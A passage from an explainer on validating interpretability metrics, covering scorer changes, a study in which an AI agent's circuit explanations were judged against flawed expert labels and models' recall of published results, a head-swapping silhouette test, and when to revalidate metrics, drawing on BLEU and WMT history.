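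To prepare for a change of scorer, a benchmark's maintainers can keep a fixed set of features, passages and explanations, including some explanations that are deliberately too broad or too narrow. They can then score the whole set with both the old and new scorers while both are available. If all scores rise by 0.06, a dictionary scored with the new scorer can't be compared directly with one scored earlier, but the order within each study may still hold. If the new scorer reverses the order of two explanations of the same feature, people need to look at them.

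### When the experts' answers are the standard

Explainers can also become good enough to expose mistakes in the answers used to judge them. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (March 2026) tested this on circuits, small groups of a model's components that together perform a task. One circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Most of the components are attention heads, which copy information from one token's position to another's.

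The researchers chose six published circuits with 8 to 64 components. Experts had already described what each component does and sorted the components into groups. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 studied each component in rounds, each time proposing several hypotheses and choosing experiments to test them. It could see which tokens an attention head attended to, translate the head's output into words, or replace that output with one from another prompt. It averaged 14.2 tool calls per component. In a simpler one-shot system, the same model received a fixed set of results and wrote an explanation straight away.

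GPT-5 judged each explanation by matching it to one of the experts' descriptions for that circuit. Both systems did fairly well, but neither matched the experts consistently, and the agent did no better overall than the one-shot system. Matching is easier when the experts described fewer groups, since a random guess is right half the time with two groups and one time in seven with seven.

Some of the disagreements came from the experts' answers. They had labelled one head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", but in the agent's experiments on 150 ordinary texts, the head attended mainly to the previous token in only 42% of cases. In another circuit, several heads that were supposed to fetch the right object from a list didn't do so across 500 examples. An explainer that describes such a head correctly gets a lower score because its description doesn't match the experts' label.

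Comparing only the final answers also leaves out how the systems reached them. The agent tested its hypotheses on new kinds of sentences, such as ones with companies in place of people. The one-shot system couldn't run such tests, but the evaluation didn't count them in the agent's favor.

Another problem was that the models could recall published results. When the researchers asked Claude about the "Mary and John" circuit without giving it any data, it listed the heads and their functions from the published study. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the study. This was not obvious from the agent's work, because Claude never mentioned recognising the task, mostly avoided the paper's terms, and still got some heads wrong. For a different circuit, Claude said it didn't know the study but guessed a similar mechanism anyway.

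To see how much memory mattered, the researchers mixed the experimental results with shuffled ones. Accuracy hardly changed until the shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mix, and then it fell sharply. Memory alone can't explain the performance, because a system that relied only on memory would have done equally well with pure noise. But memory may still have helped when the data were clear, since a model might use a remembered answer unless the evidence contradicts it. Renumbering the heads before the agent sees them would help test this.

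Feature explanations carry the same risk. OpenAI's explanations and scores for GPT-2 XL have been public since 2023, and Chen notes that they may be in Jev's training data. A newly trained dictionary avoids this problem because nobody has published explanations of its features.

### A test that swaps components

The Pitfalls researchers also propose a test that needs no expert answers. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output. For each pair of heads, they swap the weights that decide where a head looks (KQ) and, separately, the weights that decide what it copies (OV). The distance between the heads is the average change in the model's next-token probabilities:

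$$\text{dist}(h_1,h_2)=\tfrac12\Big(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{KQ}}+\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{OV}}\Big)$$

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, also used in the ablation score. The silhouette score measures how well a grouping puts heads that are close together in the same group. If *p* is a head's average distance to the rest of its own group and *q* is its average distance to the nearest other group, the score is (*q* − *p*)/max(*p*, *q*), averaged over all heads. It runs from −1 to 1.

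The last column of the table gives the Kendall correlation between a grouping's silhouette score and its agreement with the experts' groups.

| Circuit | Random groups | Experts | Agent (mean) | One-shot (mean) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 | 0.74 |
| Mary and John, Pythia | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
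| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.38 |

The experts' groups beat random ones on all five circuits, which is good evidence that the test measures something real. The correlation is missing only for the Pythia circuit, which contains the disputed previous-token head. The experts' groups may be less accurate there, but one disputed head isn't enough to show that.

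The researchers call the test a proof of concept. It covers only attention heads, and it evaluates the groups but not their descriptions, so exchanging the descriptions of two groups would not change the silhouette score. Heads with little influence could also seem alike only because swapping them changes nothing. The researchers suggest using the score to choose the best of several runs, but the chosen run would then need a fresh check, as with any selection by score.

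### When to validate again

A metric's validation can soon stop holding, even if the metric stays the same. BLEU has hardly changed since 2002, yet Mathur and colleagues cite a review in which its correlation with human judgments on English–German and German–English translation changed every year from 2006 to 2016. The correlation was low until about 2012, possibly because strong systems built on hand-written rules tended to get low BLEU scores. It recovered as those systems disappeared. Feature scores could similarly underrate good explanations in an unfamiliar style, and the experts' carefully qualified explanations in the SPAR study may be an example.

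It is therefore better to validate again when the scorer, explainer or type of dictionary changes than on a fixed schedule. Hosted models change so often that this will usually mean validating at least once a year. A new explainer requires new human ratings, because the old ratings cover the old explanations. A new scorer can be checked against the existing ratings if they cover explanations as good as the ones it will have to judge.

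Each year, WMT provides new texts, current translation systems and new human ratings, which are most of what such a check needs. The organisers also run older metrics each year. In 2019, Ma and colleagues included 11 of these baselines, partly to avoid losing knowledge from one year to the next. Results from different years are still hard to compare because the method keeps changing. For example, according to Gao and colleagues, people rated different texts for different systems from 2020 to 2023, and the same texts for all systems in 2024 and 2025.

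Between full validations, researchers can have people rate a random sample of a study's features, then combine those ratings with the automatic scores using Gao and colleagues' method. If a new scorer is worse than the old one, this produces a wider confidence interval instead of a wrong ranking that nobody notices.
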